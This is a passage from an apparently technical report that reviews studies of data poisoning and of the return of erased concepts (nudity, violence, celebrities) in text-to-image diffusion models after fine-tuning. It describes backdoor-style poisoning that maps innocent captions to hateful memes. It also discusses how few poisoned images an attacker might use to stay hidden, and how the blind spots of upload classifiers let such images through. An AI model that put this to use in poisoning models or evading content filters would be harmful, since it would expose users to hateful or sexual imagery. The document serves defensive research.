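Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, showed how quickly this kind of learning can happen in a model that has had nothing erased. Their attacker wants an ordinary request, such as one for a cat picture, to produce a hateful meme. To do this, the attacker fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 versions of the meme, each paired with the innocent caption. The researchers then generated 100 pictures from the innocent request and used an image encoder to measure their similarity to the meme.

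Twenty pairs worked for all four memes, and five pairs worked for some. After training on five pairs, the similarity was 77% for an antisemitic caricature but 53% for a cartoon frog. Wu and colleagues set no cut-off for success, so judging what worked depends partly on looking at the pictures.

The caption also mattered a lot. Five pictures of the frog captioned as a dog gave a similarity of 49%, while five captioned as a cartoon frog gave 85%. Presumably the model has less to learn when the caption already fits the picture. The implication for erased models is unclear, because erasure changed how they respond to captions that accurately describe nudity.

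In these experiments, the attacker runs the training, and the sets contain at most a few harmless pictures. The program also went through each set 40 times, so even the five-pair runs involved 200 harmful draws. If the same five pictures were in a studio's set of 1,000, only 40 of 8,000 draws would be harmful. Because the number of passes was fixed, the 50-pair runs had ten times as much training as the five-pair runs, which may explain some of the extra effect of the larger sets.

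Using more poisoned pairs also did visible damage. In one case the FID rose from 46.8 with five pairs to 160.3 with 50, compared with 40.4 for the untouched model. Requests for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes began to produce the meme as well. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to use few pairs, regardless of any filtering.

Wu and colleagues did not test erased models, so their results are only loosely comparable to this report's main threat. They attached a picture to an unrelated word and measured success by what that one word produced. Someone who poisons an erased model wants to restore a whole category of pictures across many prompts. This could take more samples, because the developer has trained the model away from the category, or fewer, because most of the necessary knowledge is still in the model, so five and twenty are neither upper nor lower limits for erased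 models.

The paper includes one test with nudity. The attacker used twenty poisoned pictures plus one clean picture of a dog, and a request for a cat then produced naked women. Wu and colleagues show sample images from this test but no score. The test used Stable Diffusion 2, which is somewhat more like an erased model than version 1.4 is because its training data was filtered, though it could still draw nudity.

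### Share against number

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters. The researchers repeatedly trained the same generator from scratch on collections that differed in size and in how many unsafe images they contained. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence and self-harm. The models in the table below all trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers tested them on 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which were attempts to get unsafe pictures.

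| Images in the training set | Unsafe images | Share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 (with duplicates) | 9.6% | 26.4% |

Shrinking the collection from 7.9 million images to 1 million while keeping the share of unsafe images constant removed seven eighths of the unsafe images but hardly changed the rate of unsafe outputs. Keeping the same 96,000 unsafe images and removing harmless ones instead raised that rate from 20.6% to 26.2%. With a fixed amount of training, the rate depended on the share of unsafe images rather than their number.

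When the amount of training is fixed, raising the share of harmful samples also raises the number of harmful draws. To separate the two, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at a share of 0.6% for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share to 1.2% without longer training raised the rate by 1.6 points. Both changes double the number of harmful draws, so the difference suggests that the share has an effect of its own. That difference is only 1.2 points on a reduced test of 4,000 prompts, however, and could be due to chance. The better evidence is that the rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every check through most of the extra training.

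I would be wary of carrying this rule over to fine-tuning, however.

Training from scratch runs until the model has more or less settled, but fine-tuning usually stops long before that, so the length of the run matters a lot, as it did for SDD in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The rule had also begun to fail at 100,000 images, where the rate was clearly higher at the same 1.2% share, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to reduced variety. Fine-tuning sets are often a hundred or a thousand times smaller still.

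Fine-tuning can increase unsafe output even with no poisoned samples. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on a small collection of attractive pictures that four classifiers had judged entirely safe. In the model trained without unsafe images, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, a bigger increase than including 1.2% unsafe images in its original training would have caused. The rise can hardly be a return of suppressed content, because nobody had erased anything from this model and its training data had contained few unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the model more capable and realistic in general, and therefore better at drawing unsafe things too.

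### The minimum dose is unmeasured

No published study appears to have measured the smallest amount of poisoned data that restores nudity in an erased model. Li and colleagues come closest, but in their design the number and share of poisoned samples change together, and the result they describe concerns shares of 20% and above. There seem to be no experiments on violence that fine-tune erased models on mixed data.

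Other low figures in the literature come from different kinds of experiments. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that lightweight fine-tuning can restore erased concepts, but its two methods are designed to target the concept and do not vary the share of harmful data. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) report that training on a single prompt can undo the safety tuning of language models. Microsoft (2026) gives a figure of ten prompts for the image generator in the same project. In this work, the attacker runs the training and rewards the model for harmful outputs, so it is not data poisoning.

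A proper measurement would hold the number of draws fixed, vary the number of harmful images and the dataset size separately, and include a harmless run of the same length for each erased model. It would need to test harmful-image shares of 1% and below, because those are the shares a contributor could plausibly manage.

It would also need a large test. Suppose two fine-tuned models both have a true nudity score of about 17%, roughly ESD's score after fine-tuning on harmless DreamBench++ pictures. With 931 prompts and three runs each, the difference between their measured scores would have a standard error of about one point from chance alone, before counting any variation between training runs. The test could not reliably detect a poison that added one point. Any "minimum dose" therefore depends partly on the size of the test and partly on how much nudity the researcher requires before calling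 the concept restored.

### What a filter lets through

A hosted fine-tuning service can inspect everything a customer uploads. It can run a classifier over the pictures, check the captions against them, and delete anything suspicious or refuse the whole upload. Because it keeps the weights, it can also test the finished model and filter its outputs. A studio can screen its contributors' pictures in the same way.

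Suppose a classifier catches each harmful image with probability $r$ and the service deletes what it catches. The chance that at least one of $k$ harmful images gets through is

$$P=1-r^k$$

For $r=0.95$ and $k=20$, the chance that at least one image survives is 64%. The filter is still useful, because on average only one of the twenty images survives, and the chance that five or more survive is about 0.3%. An attacker would have to upload about 100 images to expect five to survive, and the filter would then flag about 95 images from one customer.

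One surviving explicit image might not be enough to restore the concept. If training makes 8,000 draws from a set of 1,000 pictures, it would use that image about eight times, or once per thousand draws, compared with one explicit draw in five in the 20% runs by Li and colleagues. The model might also learn to reproduce that picture without improving at generating nudity in general. Nobody seems to have tested a single explicit picture in a mixed set, so this is an inference from how small a share of the training data it would be.

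Refusing an upload if even one image is flagged would be far stricter. All of the attacker's images would then have to pass, and for five images the chance is about three in ten million. But this rule would also block many honest customers. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, an upload of 1,000 harmless pictures will almost certainly trigger at least one alarm. In practice, a service would have to tolerate some flagged pictures or pay people to review them.

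All these figures assume independence, meaning that a classifier that misses one harmful image is no more or less likely to miss the next. Real classifiers miss some kinds of images more often than others. Wu and colleagues cite one that was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44% accurate on hateful memes. If we treat 44% as the catch rate, about 11 of 20 memes would get past the filter. The attacker chooses the images and will prefer a kind that the filter handles badly, so a catch rate measured on ordinary unsafe images may be a poor guide to how many of the attacker's images it will catch.

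Similar images also tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, where the classifier passes all twenty or none, the chance that any get through drops from 64% to 5%. But in that 5% of cases all twenty get through, which would practically never happen if each image passed or failed independently.

The measured size of the blind spots depends on which classifiers do the checking. Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard to remove 96,000 unsafe images from their pool, then ran three other classifiers on the rest. At least one of the three flagged 14.7% of the remaining images, which is more than a million, and a majority flagged 1.0%, or roughly 78,000. Some of the disagreement arises because the classifiers follow different policies on what counts as "unsafe". Still, a service that deleted every image flagged by any classifier would lose about one in seven.

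To detect poisoning in a finished model, a service would have to test it with prompts that probe for the erased content and compare the scores with those of a model fine-tuned on harmless data. On safe prompts, all the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained on different shares of unsafe images produced about 1% unsafe pictures. General picture quality is also a poor indicator. When Wu and colleagues added one clean picture to their twenty poisoned ones, the FID for the antisemitic caricature fell from 91.9 to 49.4, not far above the untouched model's 40.4.

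## Seven erasure methods tested with unrelated images

Fine-tuning on harmless images alone raised nudity scores in both Gao's and Li's experiments. Suriyakumar and colleagues devoted a paper to this kind of benign fine-tuning. They posted it in October 2024, revised it in February 2025, presented it at a workshop that year, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

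The fuller version covers seven erasure methods: ESD, SDD, UCE, MACE, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS. EraseDiff resembles ESD but treats erasure as two nested optimisation problems. SalUn and SHS first look for the weights that matter most to a concept, then retrain them.

### Four things to erase

In every test, the researchers erased a target from Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured how often the model still drew it, fine-tuned the model on pictures meant to exclude it, and measured again. The four targets were a hundred celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content. The unsafe category combined self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, but did not include nudity.

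The fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps and used LoRA, except for the UCE models, where it changed all the weights. For the celebrity task, the training set held 25 generated pictures each of ten other celebrities. For the object task, it held five pictures each of eight other things, such as trout, roses and oak trees.

These are the percentages of test images in which a classifier found the erased content:

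| Method | Celebrities, before | After | Objects, before | After | Unsafe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | – | – |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
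| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

SDD has no unsafe scores because erasing unsafe content left the model unable to draw anything at all.

The celebrity result is the strongest evidence that erasure is incomplete. A model cannot learn what a hundred other people look like from pictures of ten, so when ESD's score rose from 14% to 95%, the faces must have come from something the erasure had left in the weights. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) separately reached a similar conclusion. It fine-tuned erased models on ten concepts in turn, and erased concepts returned even when the fine-tuning prompts were general or unrelated.

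Relearning also took little training. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE, 20 steps of fine-tuning brought the recognition rate to 12%, and a full run on only 50 pictures brought it to 16%. More steps and more pictures each increased relearning.

Iron Man came back less readily. EraseDiff's score rose from zero to 37% and MACE's from 10% to 27%, but ESD, SDD and SalUn reached only 10%, and UCE stayed at zero. All the published scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so each is probably based on only about 30 images, and a 10% score would mean three images.

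After erasing cars from a model and then fine-tuning it, the researchers also found that it sometimes generated cars when asked for an aeroplane. This failure is unpleasant for a developer because the user has not asked for the erased content. But it was rare, occurring on at most 0.77% of 2,000 prompts for any method and never for three of the seven. The experiment covered only objects, so the rate for violence could be higher or lower.

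### What "unrelated" meant for unsafe content

The fine-tuning pictures for the unsafe task came from I2P, which also supplied the test prompts. I2P lists, for each prompt, the percentage of ten sample images that Q16 classified as inappropriate. This was at least 70% for the test prompts and zero for the fine-tuning prompts.

The two sets therefore come from opposite ends of the same collection, and "unrelated" describes them less well than it describes trout and cars. I2P includes all of these prompts because of their link to inappropriate content. The fine-tuning pictures could easily share subjects, styles and moods with the test pictures without showing anything Q16 flags.

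Some of the unrelated images may have shown inappropriate content. If a prompt produces an inappropriate picture one time in ten, the chance that ten samples contain none is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so about a third of such prompts would score zero. For a prompt that does so one time in twenty, the chance is 60%. If Q16 regularly misses some kind of violent image, prompts for that kind would pass as harmless every time.

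Suriyakumar and colleagues give set sizes for the celebrity and object tasks but not for the unsafe task, and they do not report checking its pictures by eye. The set may well have contained only a handful of unsafe pictures, or none. But because a little harmful data may have got in, the unsafe task is weaker evidence than the celebrity task that harmless data can undo an erasure. It is arguably closer to practice, since a hosted service that screened its uploads with Q16 would end up with a similar training set.

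### How much of the erasure was left

ESD, EraseDiff and SHS all lost most of their effect on unsafe content. ESD's rate rose from 54.7% to 84.0%, EraseDiff's from 31.7% to 87.6% and SHS's from 40.3% to 84.8%.

The table doesn't include the base model's rate, but the choice of test prompts gives a rough idea of it. Q16 had flagged at least seven of ten samples for each prompt, so the base model should score somewhere in the seventies or eighties. New samples would score slightly lower than the old ones, since some prompts qualified by luck. After fine-tuning, four different erased models scored between 84% and 88%, which looks very much like a return to their common starting point.

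Take 85% as a working guess. Then ESD had removed about 30 points and kept one of them, and EraseDiff and SHS kept nothing.

SalUn rose only from 84.0% to 87.2% because it had erased almost nothing, which left little to relearn. The small rise is therefore not evidence of durability. The same applies in part to UCE, which went from 64.9% to 67.0%. A model that still produces unsafe content for two thirds of the test prompts is not safe, even if it is stable. However, UCE had removed perhaps 20 points and lost only two of them, so the little it erased mostly lasted.

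MACE did much better than either. It had the lowest rate before fine-tuning, 27.5%, and still the lowest afterwards, 31.9%. If the guess about the base model is right, MACE cut the rate by nearly 60 points and fine-tuning restored only about four of them. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that benign fine-tuning undoes erasure, or with MACE's own celebrity result, where the rate rose from 4.2% to 39.1%.

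The paper's central figures are probably medians rather than means, with the error figures taken from the range. For SalUn on Iron Man before fine-tuning, the paper reports 0.000 ± 0.033 over three seeds. Rates can't be negative, so three of them can average zero only if all three are zero, and then there would be no spread. One of the three seeds behind SalUn's unsafe score of 0.840 ± 0.217 may therefore have given a much lower rate than 84%.

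On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues report results for ESD, SDD and UCE only. ESD's unsafe rate rose from 15.5% to 78.0%, the largest rise on this task in either model, while UCE's rose from 65.2% to 71.5%. The central score for Iron Man stayed at zero in the ESD model, though a spread of 0.033 means at least one seed produced an image of him after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore restores unsafe content in version 2.1 as well as 1.4, but how much erased content returns depends heavily on both the target and the method.

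### Where UCE worked and lasted

UCE's low score after fine-tuning is meaningful for celebrities because the erasure had worked, leaving plenty of room for the faces to return. They did not return: the erased people were recognisable in 0.1% of images before fine-tuning and 0.4% after.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested UCE differently from the other methods. They first fine-tuned it with LoRA and found no relearning, so they tried fine-tuning all the weights, and then only the cross-attention weights. In both of these later tests, the rates were at most 0.4% with 5, 10 or 100 erased celebrities.

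They conjecture that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the celebrity's name directly to something more general, such as "a person". MACE instead adjusts the surrounding words and relies partly on further training, which later training can presumably undo. They also point out that UCE suits concepts tied to a particular word. A celebrity's name is such a word, since the model is unlikely to draw that person without it. Unsafe content isn't tied to one word, which would explain why UCE removed nearly all the celebrities but only a modest part of the unsafe content.

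UCE's durability in other tests is a poor guide to how well it keeps nudity erased. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, its nudity score rose from 17% to 27% after training on only animals and furniture.

### Why violence is harder than nudity

A detector can look for nudity by body part, but whether a picture shows violence often depends on how ordinary things in it relate to each other. A knife, a hand and a red stain could show a murder or someone cutting fruit. Blood, weapons, wounds, riots and battlefields also look very different from one another, and users can request any of them without the word "violence". An erasure method that relies on the concept's name will miss many of these requests.

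Measurement has the same problem, because Q16 doesn't distinguish between kinds of unsafe content. It converts an image into an embedding and labels it appropriate or inappropriate, depending on which of two learned reference points is closer.

In *Concept Score Relearning* (September 2026), Tae, Zhang and colleagues looked at violence separately from nudity. The paper is about an attack that restores erased concepts, but the rates it reports before the attack are useful on their own. They took 256 I2P prompts labelled as violent, left out those likely to produce nudity, and generated three images for each. For nudity they used 95 other prompts and a strict version of NudeNet's test that ignores feet, bellies, armpits and male chests.

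The rates below are for six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, before any relearning:

| Erasure method | Strict nudity (%) | Violence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.70 | 35.42 |
| MACE | 1.75 | 26.56 |
| EAP | 1.75 | 45.57 |
| AC | 10.53 | 45.83 |
| EraseAnything | 12.98 | 34.51 |
| ConceptPrune | 23.86 | 46.35 |

(AC teaches the model to treat the concept as a broader, harmless one. EAP adds adversarial training that protects neighbouring concepts, and ConceptPrune deletes the neurons that respond most to the target. EraseAnything was built for a newer generator, FLUX, so its row comes from a simplified version that Tae and colleagues wrote for Stable Diffusion.)

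ESD reduced strict nudity from 52.28% in the base model to 0.70%, but Q16 still flagged over a third of its images for the violence prompts. Q16 also flagged more than a quarter of the images from MACE, the best of the six methods on these prompts.

It is less clear how much violence these methods removed, because there is no rate for the unerased model for comparison. The researchers kept only prompts with an inappropriateness score above 50%, so the base model probably scores well above half, and erasure must have had some effect. A Q16 flag also doesn't establish that a picture is violent. Some of the 26% to 46% still flagged could be gloomy portraits or horror scenery in which nobody comes to harm.

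Differences of one or two percentage points between methods could easily be due to chance. At a rate of 35%, the standard error is 1.7 points if all 768 images are independent, and up to 3 points if the three images from each prompt tend to give the same result. ESD and EraseAnything are therefore statistically indistinguishable, but MACE's lead is too large to be explained by sampling error. MACE also had the lowest starting rate in Suriyakumar and colleagues' unsafe task, and this agreement between two groups using different prompts is stronger evidence for its lead than either score alone.

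On FLUX, the erased models' violence rates were lower, ranging from 12.50% to 27.73%. This does not show that erasure works better there, because FLUX may well generate less violence even without erasure, as it does with nudity. By the strict measure, unerased FLUX generated nudity for only 19.65% of the nudity prompts, compared with 52.28% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

High starting rates also make the effect of poisoning harder to detect. A three-point rise would be hard to distinguish from chance when the violence rate starts at 35%, but easy to notice in ESD's nudity score, which starts near zero.

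### A linear model of relearning

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why erased content comes back. They replace the network with a single matrix and try to prove that overlap between the new data and the erased directions causes relearning. According to their summary, any overlap makes some relearning inevitable.

In this model, a picture is a vector $x_0$ of $d$ numbers. Its noisy version is $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, as in Stable Diffusion, and the noise $\epsilon$ has variance 1 in every direction. The whole generator is a $d\times d$ matrix $W$, which predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. The fine-tuning loss is the usual one:

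$$\mathcal L_t(W)=\mathbb E\left[\lVert Wx_t-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

In this analysis, the covariance $\Sigma$ represents the fine-tuning images and measures how much they vary in each direction. Adding noise changes the covariance to $\Sigma_t=\alpha_t\Sigma+(1-\alpha_t)I$. The erased concept is a set of directions $\mathcal C$, and the matrix $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions. Erasure is exact when $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, meaning that the model's output has no component in $\mathcal C$. A second set of directions, $\mathcal S$, represents what the model can learn from the fine-tuning data, and $P_{\mathcal S}$ is the projection onto those directions.

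The paper's main bound concerns the gradient, which tells training which way to move the weights. It puts a floor under the part of the gradient that lies in the erased directions:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\rVert_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal S,\mathcal C)}\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t},\qquad \gamma(\mathcal S,\mathcal C)=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S})$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and $\gamma$ is meant to measure overlap. If $\gamma$ is above zero, training must affect the erased part of the model.

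There is no need for a bound, however, because the gradient has an exact formula. The noise is independent of the picture, so $\mathbb E[\epsilon x_t^\top]=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I$, and

$$\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=2\,\mathbb E\left[(Wx_t-\epsilon)x_t^\top\right]=2\left(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

Multiplying by $P_{\mathcal C}$ and setting $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$ removes the first term, which is the only one that contains the data:

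$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}$$

So the first push on the erased directions is the same whether the new images show naked people, oak trees or only static.

Separately, the overlap term $\gamma$ is zero in every case of interest, which reduces the bound to the trivial statement that a length is at least zero. $P_{\mathcal S}$ maps any vector at right angles to $\mathcal S$ to zero, so unless the data span every direction, $P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S}$ has an eigenvalue of zero and $\gamma=0$. If the data span every direction, then $P_{\mathcal S}=I$ and the product is just $P_{\mathcal C}$, whose smallest eigenvalue is also zero unless the erased concept takes up the entire space.

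Ignoring the zeros and taking the smallest eigenvalue within $\mathcal S$ doesn't repair the proof, which relies on a lemma that $\lVert P_{\mathcal C}X\rVert^2$ is at least $\gamma\lVert P_{\mathcal S}X\rVert^2$ for any $X$. In two dimensions, let $\mathcal C$ be the horizontal axis and $\mathcal S$ a line at 45 degrees. The eigenvalues are then ½ and 0, so the repaired overlap $\gamma$ is ½. If $X$ is vertical with length 1, its projection onto $\mathcal S$ has squared length ½. The lemma then requires its projection onto $\mathcal C$ to have squared length at least ¼, but that projection is zero.

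### Where training ends up

A gradient that ignores the data at the first step could still lead to different places, since the data re-enter once $P_{\mathcal C}W$ is no longer zero. Consider one erased direction, along which the new pictures have variance $\lambda$, and suppose that this direction varies independently of the others. Training then settles on the weight

$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\lambda+1-\alpha_t}$$

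If the new pictures contain nothing of the concept, $\lambda=0$ and $w^*=1/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The model then predicts that everything along this direction is noise. Subtracting that prediction leaves zero, so a generator trained to $w^*$ produces nothing of the erased concept. If $\lambda$ is above zero, the model learns to produce as much variation along this direction as the new pictures had.

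The linear model therefore predicts that fine-tuning restores only the content that the new data supplies, so truly unrelated images should cause no relearning.

The problem comes from the definition of exact erasure. A model with $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$ predicts no noise in the erased directions, so it removes none, and the finished picture keeps random noise there. Fine-tuning on any pictures will restore the ability to remove that noise. In this model, that repair accounts for most of the weights' movement back into the erased directions.

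A second bound in the paper concerns the size of the change. Suriyakumar and colleagues state it for any update confined to $\mathcal C$, but it can't hold for all of them, because an update can be arbitrarily small. Their proof covers the best-sized step along the gradient. For a single direction and exact erasure, that step is $w^*$, which grows as $\lambda$ shrinks, so the weights move further when the new data overlap less with the erased concept. At $\alpha_t=0.5$, the weight moves by 1.41 if the new pictures have no variance along the erased direction and by 0.71 if they have a variance of 1.

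The linear model explains why fine-tuning on any data initially changes the erased directions. The noise covers every direction, so the loss has something to correct in all of them. But the linear model does not represent prompts, layers or what the base model could draw, so it cannot explain why celebrities erased with ESD came back while those erased with UCE did not, or how a particular face returns when the new data do not contain it. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may not extend to nonlinear networks, but it does not support their claim about overlap even in the linear case.

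### Other explanations

Suriyakumar and colleagues also ran a small simulation that gives some evidence about one possible cause. They trained a diffusion model on single numbers from a bell curve centred at −2, after removing everything between −2 and −1 to represent the erased concept. They then fine-tuned it on numbers from a second curve, centred at −1, with the same gap. The model assigned a little probability to the gap before fine-tuning and more afterwards, although neither set of training numbers included any from the gap.

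The second curve's remaining numbers lie on both sides of the gap, about a quarter below it and three quarters above. Diffusion models tend to learn smooth distributions, and a smooth curve through both sides also covers the gap. If something like this happens in image generators, some "relearning" would be interpolation from similar images. This might apply to nudity, which is close to swimwear and bare shoulders, but it could not produce the face of a named celebrity.

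Unrelated images can restore an erased concept only if some knowledge of it survives in the model, and research on image classifiers suggests that surviving knowledge is easy to recover. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) erased particular training examples from classifiers until accuracy on them fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the remaining data alone brought it back to nearly 100%. Resistance depended on how far the erasure had moved the weights from the original model, and on whether a straight path between the two sets of weights passed only through working models. This explanation would fit ESD and SalUn, which start from the base model and train away from it. It fits UCE less well, because UCE edits only two sets of matrices, yet its celebrity erasure was the most durable.

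The captions may also have helped restore the erased concepts. The celebrity fine-tuning set paired pictures of ten other celebrities with captions such as "A portrait of [name]", and the test used the same sentence with an erased name. The Iron Man test also shared its caption templates with the fine-tuning set. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that sentences built like the erased ones revived them in language models even when the topics were unrelated, and that sentence form mattered more than subject. The same could happen in image generators, which also learn from captions. Repeating the celebrity test with the same pictures but differently built captions would show how much of the jump from 14% to 95% came from the wording.

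## Nudity that returns after training on cartoons

Shared subjects and captions cannot explain every case of benign relearning. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned erased models on pictures of Pokémon cartoon characters, and the models began to draw naked people again, even though the pictures show no humans and their captions contain no harmful words.

The paper appeared in November 2024, and its first author also led the work on SDD. Most experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with ESD or SDD. In some models, the erasure changed the original weights directly ("full" training). In others, it was stored in a LoRA, a separate add-on. The researchers then fine-tuned the models in one of the same two ways.

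### How much came back

Besides its body-part detector, NudeNet includes a classifier that judges whether a whole image is unsafe. Kim's group used both. These are their results for ESD before and after training on the Pokémon pictures, in per cent of images:

| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Nude, before | Nude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.20 | 13.6 | 1.80 | 2.88 |
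| Full | LoRA | 9.20 | 8.92 | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90 | 20.02 | 0.74 | 5.78 |

The base model scored 73.58% for unsafe images and 33.36% for nude ones. The model with LoRA at both stages regained nearly a quarter of the unsafe-image score that the erasure had removed, and the model with full training at both stages regained about 7%.

In the middle row, the unsafe score fell by 0.28 points and the nude score rose by half a point. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 0.02, so each is probably based on 5,000 images. If so, the difference between two unsafe scores near 9% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the fall is well within chance variation. The rise in nude images could also be chance. LoRA fine-tuning did not detectably weaken the fully trained erasure.

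One possible reason is that a small add-on can exactly cancel another small add-on, but not a change spread across all the weights. This can't be a general rule, because Suriyakumar and colleagues used LoRA fine-tuning to bring back the celebrities erased with ESD. The two kinds of erasure also differed in strength. Kim and colleagues trained the LoRA version of ESD for longer and at a higher learning rate, and they suggest that its more aggressive removal of nudity made it easier to reverse. SDD fits that pattern, both here and in Gao's experiment, where it started lowest and rose most steeply.

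In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless everyday photographs for eleven safety methods. Six methods had a better robustness score after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, four had a worse one, and one had the same score after both. ESD scored 0.950 after LoRA and 0.684 after full fine-tuning, which agrees with the first two rows of Kim's table.

The scores themselves are hard to interpret. The formula is

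$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. No change gives 0.5, so both of ESD's scores imply that fine-tuning made the model slightly safer. Some published scores don't fit the formula at all. MACE's safety score implies that 0.4% of its images were harmful before fine-tuning, so even a fall to zero would give a robustness of only 0.60, yet its published score is 0.657. The robustness tests may have used different prompts from the safety tests. Until someone explains the discrepancy, I would use these scores only to rank methods, and cautiously.

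### Cartoons with people in them

Kim's group ran a larger comparison with two more sets of pictures. One came from the Naruto cartoons, which have human characters. The other held 1,000 anime drawings that the researchers had checked for nudity, though some were still suggestive. This time they also fine-tuned the base model. They tested the models on four groups of prompts, some explicit and some only suggestive, and averaged the percentages of images with exposed body parts.

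| Model | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Anime drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The first row is the control that Gao and colleagues did not report. Training on cartoons made the base model generate less nudity, while the erased models generated more. Li and colleagues also saw a fall when they trained the base model on Pokémon pictures, from 36.0% to 32.7% on their own prompts. The rise in the erased models therefore can't be explained by fine-tuning generally increasing nudity.

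The control also helps address false positives from the detector. NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, so images from a model trained on round cartoon creatures might trigger more of these errors, but the base model's score went down after it learned the same style.

For ESD, the gap between full training and LoRA nearly disappears here. Pokémon pictures increased the score by 6.3 points with full training and 7.5 with LoRA, compared with 4.4 and 16.1 points for unsafe images in the smaller experiment. How much worse LoRA looks depends on the prompts and the measure.

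More of the erased content returned when the training pictures resembled it more closely. After training on the anime drawings, the fully trained ESD model produced exposed body parts for 71% of the most explicit prompts. The base model produced them for 77% after the same training, so the erasure had almost no remaining effect on those prompts.

Training on the anime drawings also brought back nudity on prompts that did not ask for it. On a separate group of ordinary prompts, the nudity rate for the LoRA version of SDD rose from 1% to 19%, close to the base model's 23%. Kim and colleagues add that fine-tuning an erased model on photographs of one person's face could lead it to produce nude pictures of that person. They withheld those results on ethical grounds, so we don't know how often this happens.

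### Five pictures or 848

The researchers also varied the number of Pokémon pictures from 5 to all 848 and tested the models on short prompts that mention the body. The share of unsafe images kept rising throughout training with large sets, reaching about 70% in some SDD runs, nearly the base model's level. With small sets, it rose early and then levelled off or fell.

Kim's group suggest that larger sets are more varied and so disturb the erasure in more ways. Repetition probably matters as well. In a run of 5,000 steps with four pictures a step, the model sees each picture about 24 times if the set has 848 pictures, but 4,000 times if it has only five. A model that has seen the same five cartoons that often may draw them regardless of the prompt. The researchers report that nudity decreased as models overfitted to a small set.

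The later fall is therefore poor evidence that small training sets are safe. Someone teaching a model a new character from five pictures will normally stop before the model starts copying them, and that stopping point may well be near the early peak.

### Undressed figures and signatures in FLUX

FLUX.1 [dev], a newer open-weight generator from Black Forest Labs, is not strictly an erased model, because the developer has not disclosed how, or how far, it suppressed unsafe content. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on Pokémon pictures for 1,500 steps and found that prompts about nudity then produced more undressed figures. They generated 100 images and report that the proportion of unsafe ones increased significantly, but they give no number. They chose the printed examples because those pictures had become more explicit. A few others became less explicit.

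The paper does give numbers for artists' signatures. When asked for a signed portrait, FLUX added a signature to 3% of images before fine-tuning and to 25% after 2,000 steps, although the Pokémon pictures used for training have no signatures. The paper attributes the increase to training reactivating something the developer had suppressed. But the model had also just learned to draw in a cartoon style, which may explain the increase because drawings are signed more often than photographs. Asking the original model for a signed cartoon would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

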